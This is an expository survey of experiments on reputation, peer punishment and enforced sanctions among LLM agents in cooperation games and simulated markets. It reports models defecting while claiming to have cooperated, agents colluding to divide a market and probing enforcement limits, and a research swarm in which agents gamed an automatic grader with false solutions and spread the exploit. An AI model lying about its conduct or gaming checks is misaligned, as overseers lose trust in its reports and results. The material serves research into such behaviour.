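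LLM agents can also check reports about others against their own observations. Zhu and colleagues added two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered the rest. With most models, the regular agents still got higher payoffs than the colluders, because they discounted the false reports and stopped helping agents that kept defecting. In another test, donors could report on their own conduct. Strong reasoning models mostly cooperated and told the truth. Some weaker models defected and claimed to have cooperated, which lowered their payoffs in the long run.

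In the basic game in these tests, the witness will never meet the donor again, so it gains nothing directly by reporting honestly and loses nothing by lying. Its honesty depends on the model's habits. In a market, however, witnesses would have a reason to lie, because ruining a rival's reputation could bring in customers.

### Exclusion with no way back

Permanent exclusion is rarely necessary to deter defection. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an agent gains 1 by defecting once and loses 2 by going a round without partners. If δ, the chance of another round, is at least 1/2, the expected loss of 2δ is at least as large as the gain, so the others can refuse to deal with a defector for one round and then take it back. This works provided that everyone notices the defection and refuses. Permanent exclusion is needed only when δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, or when many defections go unnoticed.

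Permanent exclusion can also remove honest agents that make mistakes. An honest agent that fails by accident in one encounter out of 20 has only a 36 percent chance of getting through 20 encounters without a failure. If one failure meant permanent exclusion, the group would soon lose most of its honest members. An agent that can never be readmitted also has the strongest reason to return under a new name.

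LLM agents can be unforgiving. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names and had them divide points among themselves for ten rounds. Chen then gave each agent a scripted history in which two members of its own group targeted it for five rounds while the rest of the group went along. When the agent later divided 10 points between one of the two who had targeted it and an uninvolved member of the other group, it gave the offender about 0 on 14 of 15 OpenAI models.

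After the five rounds, the offenders apologised, returned the points, or received a public reprimand from the rest of the group. All three improved the victim's attitude to its group, and the reprimand usually worked best. None helped the offenders. With the stronger models, they still got about 0 points at round 30, some 15 rounds after the mistreatment ended. Refusing agents that have deliberately done harm may be sensible, but an agent that refuses every offender gives them no reason to improve.

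RepuNet also makes it hard for an agent to recover once bad gossip has ended its links. Good gossip can't create new ones, so the agent needs a new encounter before it can show that it has changed. A system could arrange small trial encounters for excluded agents, much as it might give newcomers small, easily checked jobs.

### Favouritism towards one's own group

Reputation can attach to a group as well as to an individual. Earlier experiments found that LLMs strongly favour agents with the same group label, but the models in those experiments gave up nothing by being generous. Chen reproduced this result, then let agents keep points for themselves. Among models that had shown the bias, the median gap between what they gave their own group and what they gave the other group fell from about 6 points to about 2.

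The agents responded more to what they had seen others do. On 11 of 15 models, ten rounds of shared history added between 3.5 and 8 points of favouritism, and the effect extended to strangers with the same label. To find out why, Chen replaced the real histories with scripted ones. The table shows how many more points an agent gave to a member of its own group than to a member of the other group when the labels were hidden. In the script for the last column, each group favoured itself, but the candidate from the agent's own group had been mean to the agent and the outsider had been generous.

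| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone split evenly | Own group favoured the other | Mean insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

The agents mostly copied the behaviour they had observed. The 11 stronger OpenAI models let an individual's record override the group's, while the four smallest still favoured a member of their own group who had been mean. When Chen showed the labels, some mid-sized models also moved back towards favouring their own group. GPT-6 Astra split points evenly when it played with copies of itself, because every copy started that way, but it took sides after reading a history in which others had.

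Agents may therefore refuse to deal with an agent because of how others with its label behaved. Several models also punished cheats unequally, giving a cheat from their own group 1 to 4.3 points more than a cheat from the other group. After an agent had changed groups, 11 of 15 models gave the newcomer about 1 point and an established member about 9.

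## Punishment and reward between peers

An agent can't easily withhold cooperation from just one member of a group. If it stops maintaining a shared test suite because one teammate does none of the work, the teammates who do contribute suffer too. With costly punishment, an agent instead gives up some of its own payoff to reduce that of one particular agent. For example, a coding agent might use part of its computing allowance to contest a free rider's changes, which delays the free rider's work.

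### The price of punishing a free rider

In the public goods game with four players, a player that keeps its 20 tokens earns 12 more than if it had contributed them. In the standard experiments, each token spent on punishment removes three from the target, so the other players must together spend more than 4 tokens to make free riding less profitable than contributing. If they spend 5, the free rider's earnings fall from 44 to 29, less than the 32 it would have earned by contributing.

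Those 5 tokens can be a good investment. If the free rider contributes everything in the next round, each of the other three earns 8 more, so even a contributor that paid all 5 alone would come out ahead. But it would gain more if someone else paid, so each player would rather leave the punishing to others. This is called the second-order free-rider problem. As with refusal, a known end date removes the threat if players are purely self-interested, because punishing in the last round can't bring later contributions.

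Punishment also destroys wealth. The 5 tokens spent and the 15 they remove are lost to the group, while a full contribution adds only 12 to its total. The group recovers this loss only if the punishment brings at least two more rounds of full contributions. Once cooperation is established, the threat costs nothing unless someone has to carry it out. By contrast, a reward that moves one token from giver to receiver destroys nothing, but each contributor would have to receive more than 12 tokens every round to outweigh the 12 gained by free riding.

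### How people punish

Fehr and Gächter found that human players punished free riders heavily even though they gained no material benefit from it. The further a free rider fell below the group's standard, the more the other players punished them.

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports results from the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds, and players could punish each other anonymously. In Boston, players spent an average of 2.74 tokens on punishing a member who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had. If three contributors each spend that much, the free rider loses about 25 tokens, twice the gain from free riding.

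With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29 percent of players' tokens in the least cooperative city to 90 percent in the most cooperative. Some players punished others who had contributed as much as they had or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. The amount of antisocial punishment varied much more between cities than the punishment of free riders did. Some of it was probably revenge, because players did more of it after being punished. Where it was common, low contributors responded less to punishment, and in some cities the option to punish did not raise cooperation at all. So even among people, punishment helps only if it mostly falls on free riders.

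### Choosing a group with sanctions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLM agents would choose to join a group that allowed peer sanctions. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's project, which multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among the group's members. In one group, agents could then spend up to 20 more tokens on sanctions, with each token either adding 1 to another member's payoff or removing 3. The prompts set no goal, and the agents' labels changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation or take revenge on a particular agent.

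The table compares the models with people in an earlier experiment of the same design. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The last five models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free riders | Punishments per reward | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (last rounds) | near 0% (last rounds) | 1.66 | – |
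| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 | 43.5 |
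| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 | 39.8 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues distinguish four patterns over time. The four ordinary models became more cooperative. Groups of o1-mini agents became less cooperative until they contributed nothing. At low and medium effort, o3-mini agents contributed roughly the same amount whatever happened. Groups of o1-preview agents, and of o3-mini agents at high effort, swung between cooperation and defection, but each of these two results comes from a single run, compared with five runs for each of the other models.

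Unlike people, all the models rewarded more often than they punished. This affected earnings because rewards only transferred tokens between agents, while each token spent on punishment reduced their combined earnings by 4. GPT-4o agents hardly ever punished, and they earned more than Llama agents despite contributing 5 tokens less. Agents running o3-mini at high effort contributed enough to earn about 47.5 tokens each per round without punishment. They earned 37, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

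It is doubtful that sanctions caused the cooperation among the ordinary models. In single runs where each token spent on punishment had a third of its usual effect, Llama agents still contributed between 18 and 19 tokens. When agents in the cooperative groups explained their contributions, they argued for cooperation 92 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for o1-mini agents. The agents in the cooperative groups may have been inclined to contribute even without sanctions.

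The o1-mini agents could also escape punishment by joining the group without sanctions, and usually did. In 27 percent of their explanations for this choice, they mentioned wanting to keep things simple, a reason that agents in the cooperative groups almost never mentioned. Sanctions may therefore not affect the agents they are meant for if those agents can opt out.

All five of the paper's reasoning results come from early OpenAI models, though its title names reasoning itself as the problem. In Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiment, other reasoning models mostly cooperated when a good reputation made it worthwhile. Reasoning may make agents follow their incentives more closely, in which case the result depends on whether the sanctions make cooperation worthwhile.

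### Testing punishment against human data

Two experiments from 2026 tested this more directly by comparing groups with and without a punishment stage. Both used the same game as Herrmann and colleagues. Teo ran it on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with 24 groups of four agents in each condition. The last column of the table shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. A positive number means that high contributors received more punishment.

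| Parameters | Last-round contribution, no punishment | With punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

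Among people, punishment raises last-round contributions by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. The agents' contributions could not have risen that much, because they did not collapse without punishment as people's do. But every model's contributions could have risen by at least 4 tokens, and contributions fell instead.

Three of the models punished high contributors more than low ones, and only the largest clearly did the opposite. Being punished hardly changed how likely an agent was to punish others in the next round, so revenge doesn't explain this pattern. The 3-billion-parameter model punished high and low contributors about equally but had the largest fall in contributions, so poor targeting doesn't fully explain the fall. Teo warns that the targeting results were unstable. The program that read the agents' replies counted any it could not interpret as zero punishment, so the agents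 may have punished more than the program recorded.

Teo then changed only the name of the sanction, calling it a deduction, a fee, points or a punishment. Harsher names did not consistently lower contributions, and Teo concludes that the sanction's cost, not its name, caused the fall. But the names made a large difference within some models. Agents with 14 billion parameters contributed 5.9 tokens in the last round when the sanction was called points and 10.7 when it was called a punishment. Agents with 7 billion contributed 16.0 when it was called a fee, slightly more than without any sanction. These gaps between names are at least as large as the effect of the punishment stage, so a designer can't assume that a neutral name is harmless.

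Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested 12 models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Nine could be compared with and without the option to punish. In four of these, the option significantly lowered last-round contributions, in one case by 53 percent of an agent's tokens. Four of the 12 models contributed at least 97 percent of their tokens in the last round without punishment, so it could hardly have raised their contributions.

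For the typical model, agents used punishment in 97 percent of runs, and each spent 2.5 tokens per round on it. Together with the 7.5 tokens this removed, punishment destroyed 10 tokens per agent each round, while moving from no cooperation to full cooperation adds only 12. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most. Bin Tareaf takes this to mean that the groups responded to punishment in the opposite way to people, but falling contributions could also have provoked more punishment.

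### Assigning agents to punish

Strong punishment did remove defectors in a simulation by Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*. Eight agents running Llama 3 70B met in two groups of four to eat out and split the bill. Ordering the expensive meal counted as defecting, because the others paid part of it. The researchers wrote one of four strategies into each agent's prompt:

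- Reluctant cooperators defect until someone punishes them, then always cooperate.
- Easy-going cooperators always cooperate and never punish.
- Cooperator-punishers cooperate and punish defectors.
- Moralists cooperate and punish both defectors and agents that fail to punish.

Moralists, which punish both defectors and agents that fail to punish, are a remedy for the second-order free-rider problem. Suppose punishing takes 1 point from the punisher and 3 from its target. An agent that lets a defector off keeps 1 point, but loses 3 if a single moralist punishes it for doing so. Moralists also punish agents that fail to punish non-punishers, so a moralist can't gain by skipping punishment either.

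After each meal, an agent compared its payoff with that of another agent chosen at random, and a formula gave the chance that it would copy the other's strategy:

chance of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(own payoff − other's payoff)).

If the other agent's payoff is higher by 2, the chance is 88 percent. The researchers tested two starting mixes of strategies with three penalty settings each, and ran each combination once for ten rounds. When punishment removed 3 or 6 times what the punisher gave up, punishers and moralists displaced the reluctant cooperators in both mixes. When the model chose the size of the penalty, the reluctant cooperators took over, apparently because the penalties were too weak.

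This is compatible with the results of Teo and Bin Tareaf, whose agents had to decide for themselves whom to punish and how to respond. Here, the prompts told the punishers whom to punish and told the reluctant cooperators to reform, and the formula spread whichever strategies had the highest payoffs. Half or more of the agents also started out as punishers or moralists. The simulation therefore shows that heavy penalties can make cooperation the more rewarding strategy if enough agents enforce them, but not that LLM agents would enforce them unprompted. Designers can take some encouragement from Warnakulasuriya and colleagues' finding that the agents followed their assigned rules very reliably.

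### Punishing in front of others

Another way to get agents to pay to punish others is to let them earn a reputation by doing so. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o agents in 400 simulations. An agent watched a player keep $10 instead of sharing it, and could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. The agent then met a new partner, who could entrust it with money. Agents punished in 64.8 percent of cases when they knew the partner would hear about it, and in 48.9 percent when their choice stayed private.

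The difference suggests that reputation affected the agents' decisions, but the rates depend on how the researchers set the agents up. Each agent had a persona with its own background and personality, and without personas, all the agents punished.

Partners sent more of their money to agents that had punished (50 percent, versus 41 percent to those that had not), but only if the prompt asked them to consider what sort of person the agent was. The experimenters tripled whatever a partner sent. Punishers then returned 55 percent of it on average, and the others returned 45 percent. If the partner started with $10, both kinds of agent would keep about $6.75, so the punishers would be worse off by the $2 they had spent on punishing. An agent that punished only to appear trustworthy and then returned 45 percent would keep about $1.50 more per partner. It would recover its $2 with the second partner,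 and its reputation would be misleading.

Agents can also sanction each other without paying to do so. In another experiment by Cross and colleagues, groups of four played a public goods game in which two votes could exclude an agent for a round. The researchers adjusted the game so that each token contributed still returned 0.5 to every remaining player, which meant that contributors lost nothing by excluding a free rider.

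People contribute more in this game when they can both gossip and exclude than when they can only gossip. GPT-4o agents did the same if their prompt included a question about the best strategy for long-term earnings. Without that question, the option to exclude made no clear difference. When the prompt instead included a question about how they felt, the agents contributed less when they could exclude than when they could only gossip.

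### Choosing and limiting peer sanctions

Letting agents punish each other does not reliably improve cooperation, and with some models it made matters worse. Designers should therefore compare the same team with and without punishment. They should measure earnings as well as contributions, because punishment can use up all the gains from cooperation.

They could also allow agents to punish only peers who contributed less than the punisher did. This would rule out antisocial punishment by definition and would have blocked much of the misdirected punishment in Teo's groups. Fixing the size of the penalty, as in the simulation with assigned strategies, would prevent penalties too weak to deter. With both limits, peer punishment comes close to a fine set by a central rule.

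LLM agents seem to prefer rewards to punishment, so a designer might rely on rewards instead. Rewards waste less than punishment but are easy to abuse. For example, two free riders that send each other 10 tokens every round lose nothing, and both appear to have earned a reward. Payments agreed in advance for specific work are harder to fake.

None of these tests used a leading model of 2026, so they are weak evidence of how well such models would choose their targets. In Chen's experiment, stronger and more recent models gave almost nothing to agents that had mistreated them, but they lost nothing by withholding points. This does not show whether they would accept a loss to punish an agent that had harmed the whole group.

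Agents in the games also see exactly what the others contributed, which real teams rarely know. Suppose that one time in five, agents mistake a contributor for a free rider or the reverse. A penalty then has to exceed 20 tokens, rather than 12, to make free riding a loss, because some free riders escape it and some contributors are punished by mistake. Even if everyone contributed, mistaken punishment would destroy more than 5 of the 12 tokens each agent gains from cooperation per round.

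## Sanctions imposed by a common authority

When a common authority imposes sanctions, agents don't have to use their own resources to punish each other, so the second-order free-rider problem disappears. The authority might be the platform that runs the agents, the company that owns their codebase, or a program that applies fixed rules. It can return the money from fines to the shared budget, so fines need not destroy wealth. But it still has to find out who defected, and it will sometimes be wrong.

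### How large a fine has to be

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 1 by defecting instead of cooperating, whatever its partner does. If the authority detects a defection with probability *p* and then imposes a fine *F*, a defector loses *pF* on average, so the fine deters defection if *pF* exceeds 1. If the authority detects a quarter of all defections, the fine has to exceed 4.

Suppose the authority also fines cooperators by mistake, with probability *q*. Cooperating then costs *qF* on average, and only the difference between the two expected fines deters:

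(p − q) × F > 1.

If *p* is 0.25 and *q* is 0.05, the fine has to exceed 5, and cooperators lose at least 0.25 a round on average, a quarter of the 1 unit that each agent gains from mutual cooperation.

| Chance of fining a defector | Chance of fining a cooperator | Fine must exceed | Cooperator's average loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 10 | 1.50 |
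| 0.50 | 0.05 | 2.2 | 0.11 |

In the third row, cooperators lose more to mistaken fines than they gain from cooperation. This happens whenever *p* is less than twice *q*, unless the authority returns the money. Better detection therefore helps more than a larger fine, because it deters defectors and also reduces what cooperators lose to mistaken fines.

A fine of more than 5 also exceeds what an agent can earn in one round of this game. The authority would have to take it from a deposit or from later earnings, or suspend the agent instead. A cooperating agent suspended for three rounds loses about 6, but its partners also lose the chance to play those rounds with it.

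To protect honest agents from false alarms, an authority can ignore a certain number of complaints. Dishonest agents can then hide behind the same tolerance. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) analyses this problem in a marketplace where LLM agents sell goods and lose reputation when buyers complain. A seller that lies about a share *f* of its goods draws complaints at a rate of *q* + *f*(*p* − *q*). If the rule tolerates complaints up to a fraction *m* above the honest rate *q*, the seller can lie without penalty as long as *f* is no more than

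m × q / (p − q).

If *p* and *q* stay the same and *m* is 0.5, the seller could lie about one item in eight. In the paper's own setting, the harm such a seller does to buyers rises from 0.023 to 0.125 when the rate of false complaints goes from 5 to 20 percent.

LLM sellers that the researchers told to exploit the tolerance could not judge how far to go, and they lost their reputations by lying far more than it allowed. They did less harm under a rule that penalised every complaint above the tolerated level (0.24 to 0.35) than under one that acted only when complaints crossed an alarm threshold (0.52 to 0.71), because the second rule let them profit between alarms.

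### Cooperation at the expense of others

An authority may also need to stop agents from cooperating. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the total quantity determines the price. Suppose two firms can each make products A and B, and the price of each product is 100 minus half the number of units sold. Firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and firm 2's costs are the reverse.

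| What the firms do | Firm 1 earns | Firm 2 earns | Price of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sell both products and compete | 1,444 | 1,444 | 63 |
| Each sells only the product it makes more cheaply | 1,800 | 1,800 | 70 |
| Firm 1 sells only A, firm 2 sells B and some A | 1,200 | 2,000 | 60 |

For the firms, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Dividing the market is the cooperative choice, and a firm that breaks the arrangement gains 200 while its partner loses 600. But when both firms keep to it, buyers pay about a tenth more for each product and get fewer units. Collective welfare excludes those buyers because they are not among the agents. Trust scores, gossip and peer punishment could all help such firms maintain their cartel.

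LLM agents can reach such arrangements quickly. In Anthropic's pricing game, every seller paid the same wholesale price of 10. In the first round, one agent argued that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to agree on who would serve which niche.

The sellers without a private channel could match prices through a public list of offers, but matching prices do not prove that anyone is enforcing a cartel. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how agents would react if one of them undercut the rest. In a cartel, the others would cut their own prices enough to make undercutting unprofitable. Agents can also reach high prices because of how they learn or make decisions, without any threat of retaliation. The paper tests for retaliation by forcing one agent to change its behaviour for one period, for instance by cutting its price by 10 percent,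 and measuring the rival's response. An authority that sees only prices and quantities would find it harder to tell the two cases apart.

### Enforced rules in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether an authority could stop LLM agents from dividing a Cournot market. Their system works in four steps:

1. Before the first round, it publishes a file that lists every state a firm can be in, every permitted move between states, and the penalties. The main states are active, warning, fined and suspended. Nobody can change the file during the run.
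2. In each round, a program called the Oracle checks the public record of quantities and market shares. It opens a case if the firms change their output in the same direction at once, if their outputs stay unusually similar for several rounds, if one firm dominates a product, or if a firm concentrates on one product.
3. Another program, the Controller, checks that the file permits the proposed move. It then changes the firm's state, applies the penalty and adds an entry to a permanent log.
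4. Each firm receives a notice with its own status, the other firm's status and advice on how to recover.

Neither program uses an LLM, so firms can't avoid a penalty by arguing. A warning costs nothing. Fines are 35, 75 or 100 percent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and rise with repeated violations. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period, such as five rounds.

Warnings and suspensions expire, and a firm that has two clean rounds in a row earns a credit that lowers its fine by one level. A firm gets no relief while a product remains too concentrated. In a market with two firms, this means that one sells more than about 77 percent of the product.

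Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues state the deterrence condition as *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *S* is the expected loss from sanctions and Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding. In the example above, Δπ is 356. A fine of 35 percent of a profit of 1,800 is 630, which deters if *p* is at least 0.57. A fine of 100 percent deters if *p* is at least 0.2. But the condition counts the extra profit from only one round. If the firms divide the market for four rounds before anyone penalises them, each gains 1,424, and the sanction has to exceed that total. In the experiment, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average.

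The experiment used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs. The agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit and could not message each other. There were three conditions, with 90 runs each. In the first, the agents played without governance. In the second, their prompts included written principles that prohibited collusion and market division and warned that they might be monitored, but there were no penalties. In the third, the system enforced its rules. The collusion score runs from 0 to 4 and rises as the firms specialise, and as products become concentrated in one firm, beyond what competition would produce.

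| | No governance | Written principles | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The principles alone made little difference overall. Pairs of Grok agents colluded less under them, but pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more. The enforced rules lowered the score in all six pairings.

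Deterrence came from actual penalties as well as the threat of them. Over the 90 runs, the system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had none of these. Agents had to incur penalties, often several times, before they changed course, or incurred them while they kept testing the limits.

It is also unclear how much buyers gained. The collusion score measures specialisation and concentration, which the Oracle also monitors and the notices tell firms to avoid. Firms could improve their scores by selling some of each product while still holding back their total output. Profits fell by 16 percent compared with no governance, but fines probably account for part of that. Some specialisation is efficient when each firm makes one product more cheaply, so a rule against it can raise costs.

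The notices gave firms feedback as well as penalties, which complicates the comparison with written principles. A condition with the same notices but no fines would show how much the fines mattered.

Fines were less effective in another experiment. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a market in which two or three agents set prices and an LLM, called the Warden, decides on fines. The Warden generally had only a minor effect on collusion, and with some prompts it did not help at all. Its fines came to a few percent of the firms' profits, whereas a single fine in *Institutional AI* took at least 35 percent of a round's profit. In the worked example, dividing the market raises profits by 25 percent, so fines of a few percent would not make it unprofitable. The experiments also differ in market type and in who sets the fines, so the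 size of the fines may not fully explain the different results.

Another risk of using an LLM as the authority is that it may break the rules itself. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) placed agents in simulated government roles and scored them for rule-breaking and abuse of power. They argue that developers should establish an agent's integrity before giving it authority.

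### Starting small and escalating

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities manage shared resources without exhausting them. One principle she drew from successful communities is graduated sanctions, under which a first offence brings a mild penalty and repeated offences bring heavier ones. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents. An authority could raise fines, restrict an agent's abilities further or exclude the agent for longer when violations are repeated or the evidence is stronger.

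Escalation reduces the harm from false alarms. With *p* at 0.25 and *q* at 0.05, a constant defector is five times as likely as a cooperator to be fined in any one round. If the authority imposes a heavy penalty only after finding three violations within ten rounds, a constant defector has a 47 percent chance of receiving it and a cooperator about 1 percent, so the defector is roughly 40 times as likely to receive it. This assumes that the detector's mistakes are independent. If the detector keeps flagging the same agent's honest work, waiting for three findings gives that agent little protection.

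Mild first penalties also let agents keep cheating. If the authority detects a quarter of defections and begins with a free warning, an agent can defect about four times before being warned. It can then cooperate until the warning expires and start again. In one run of *Institutional AI*, a firm warned in round 5 remained under review until round 11. If every warning lasted six rounds, an agent could defect in about four rounds out of ten without being fined. An authority can prevent this by remembering warnings after they expire.

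In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) designs such a ladder for a knowledge base that AI agents write and review together. Violations lead first to warnings, then to limits on how often the agent can act, then to the loss of privileges, and finally to a ban. Coordinated manipulation and abuse of the system count for more than poor content. The system counts violations over a window of 50 rounds, which makes it harder for an agent to escape the ladder by pausing briefly.

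Johnson adapts the ladder to two features of LLM agents. Many keep no memory between sessions, so they can't learn from past penalties. The system therefore has to enforce each restriction itself, for example by rejecting requests above the limit. For these agents, a sanction limits the damage but doesn't deter them. It can still influence the person or company that operates the agent, whom the system notifies at the ladder's higher levels.

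An agent may also break rules because of a software fault. Johnson proposes looking at the pattern of errors, since random errors suggest a fault while errors that consistently favour bad content suggest manipulation. A faulty agent goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a slower queue. Quarantine doesn't move the agent up the ladder of sanctions, but it has a time limit, after which the ordinary sanctions apply.

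There is little evidence for any of this yet. Johnson simulated 100 agents of seven types, including malicious, lazy and faulty ones, for 500 rounds. The agents followed simple programmed behaviour and did not use LLMs. According to Johnson, none of them committed enough violations to receive even the lowest sanction, and removing the ladder of sanctions left every result unchanged. Yet Johnson also reports that between 3.3 and 6.8 percent of honest and faulty agents received at least a second-level sanction. These results contradict each other, so the simulation provides no reliable evidence of how often the ladder would punish the wrong agents.

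Johnson suggests that the sanctions were never triggered because the thresholds were too lenient, or because the reputation system had already reduced the influence of bad agents. Hiding reviewers' votes from each other until all had voted helped more than any other mechanism tested. Without it, the share of accepted entries that were good fell from 82.6 to 74.4 percent in the milder scenario. When agents make mistakes by copying each other, a procedural change like this may be more useful than a penalty.

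### A threat that nobody enforced

In September 2026, press reports described a Google DeepMind experiment that had rules but almost no enforcement. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, and The Next Web, in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, summarise the paper, *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*.

The researchers gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents could post on a public board, message each other privately and read a shared library, to which the system added every accepted solution. In the prompts, the researchers forbade cheating and warned that any attempt would be detected and receive zero credit. The automatic grader was the only means of enforcing this threat.

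The agents solved 37 problems honestly in just under an hour. Then one discovered a way to get false solutions past the grader. Its solutions went into the library, where other agents found them and copied the method. Within 27 minutes, the swarm had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

| Group | Share of agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and cheated |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then cheated |
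| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and raised the alarm |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed the cheating |

The converts had watched others cheat without consequence, and one concluded that the threat "now appears to be a bluff". Deterrence depends on an agent's own estimate of *p*, which these agents could base on what happened to others. The wording of a threat is a weaker guide to *p*. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), for instance, a purchasing agent reads only that a fine is "unlikely but possible", "possible" or "likely", which the researchers treat as chances of 20, 50 and 80 percent. The DeepMind agents' prompt promised certain detection, but this had little influence on them once they had seen evidence against it.

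The threat was also too weak as written. An agent that couldn't solve a problem honestly would get zero credit for it anyway, so any chance of escaping detection made cheating worthwhile. To deter such an agent, the authority would have had to suspend it or take away credit it had already earned.

The rules also made honesty less and less rewarding. Each problem went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted solution. Honest agents lost problems they were still working on, and some of those who started cheating gave this as their reason. If the authority had cancelled false solutions and reopened the problems, honest work would have kept its value.

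The whistleblowers audited the library, warned their peers, called for boycotts and proposed repairs. Some demanded that the organisers strip the cheats of their credit. They sent their complaints to a feedback channel that they believed led to the organisers, but nobody read the messages until the researchers did so after the run. The agents had no way to dispute a solution, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that had submitted it.

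With little effort, the whistleblowers found the violations, named those responsible and supplied evidence that others could check, which is much of what a common authority needs. An authority that read their reports could have raised *p* considerably, but it would have had to act within minutes. One option is to let a report freeze the credit for a solution until someone has examined it, and to penalize false reports so that agents can't use them to block rivals.

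At least one whistleblower suspected that the researchers had planted the problems to test for cheating, which may have influenced its behaviour. The Next Web reports that cheating and resistance also appeared in other runs, but the exact shares are for one model in one setting. DeepMind's researchers conclude that such swarms need graduated sanctions and ways to resolve conflicts. They argue against cutting off communication, because the channels that spread the cheating also let agents expose it.

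### Letting agents write the rules

Ostrom also held that the people bound by rules should take part in changing them. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tests this with GovSim-SelfGovern. This simulation builds on GovSim, in which LLM agents share a fishery and must limit their catch to sustain it.

Five agents fish for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 units of fish a round. After each harvest, the remaining stock doubles, up to the lake's capacity. If the lake starts full at 100 units, the agents can catch 50 and the other 50 will grow back to 100. An agent that can't cover its needs from its catch or its savings starves and leaves the game permanently.

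After fishing, the agents discuss what to do and may propose laws, which they write as short Python programs. A law can limit catches, fine agents, move savings into or out of a shared treasury, or remove an agent from the group. The system tests each law on a copy of the game and shows the agents a preview of its effects. If a majority votes for the law, it takes effect and runs again in every later round.

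Rehm ran the game with eight models and three kinds of lake. The last two columns of the table show how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Agents that the group had voted out do not count as starved.

| Lake | Sustainable catch per round | Group's needs per round | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
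| Too small | falls to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

Self-government seems to have helped when there was enough fish, although the difference loses statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. It did little when fish were scarce. In the smallest lake, the group had to rely on savings or become smaller. The agents often drafted laws that removed members but seldom passed them. Across all three lakes, laws whose preview named the agents to be removed made up 16.9 percent of proposals. Only 1.6 percent of these laws passed, compared with 35.4 percent of catch limits.

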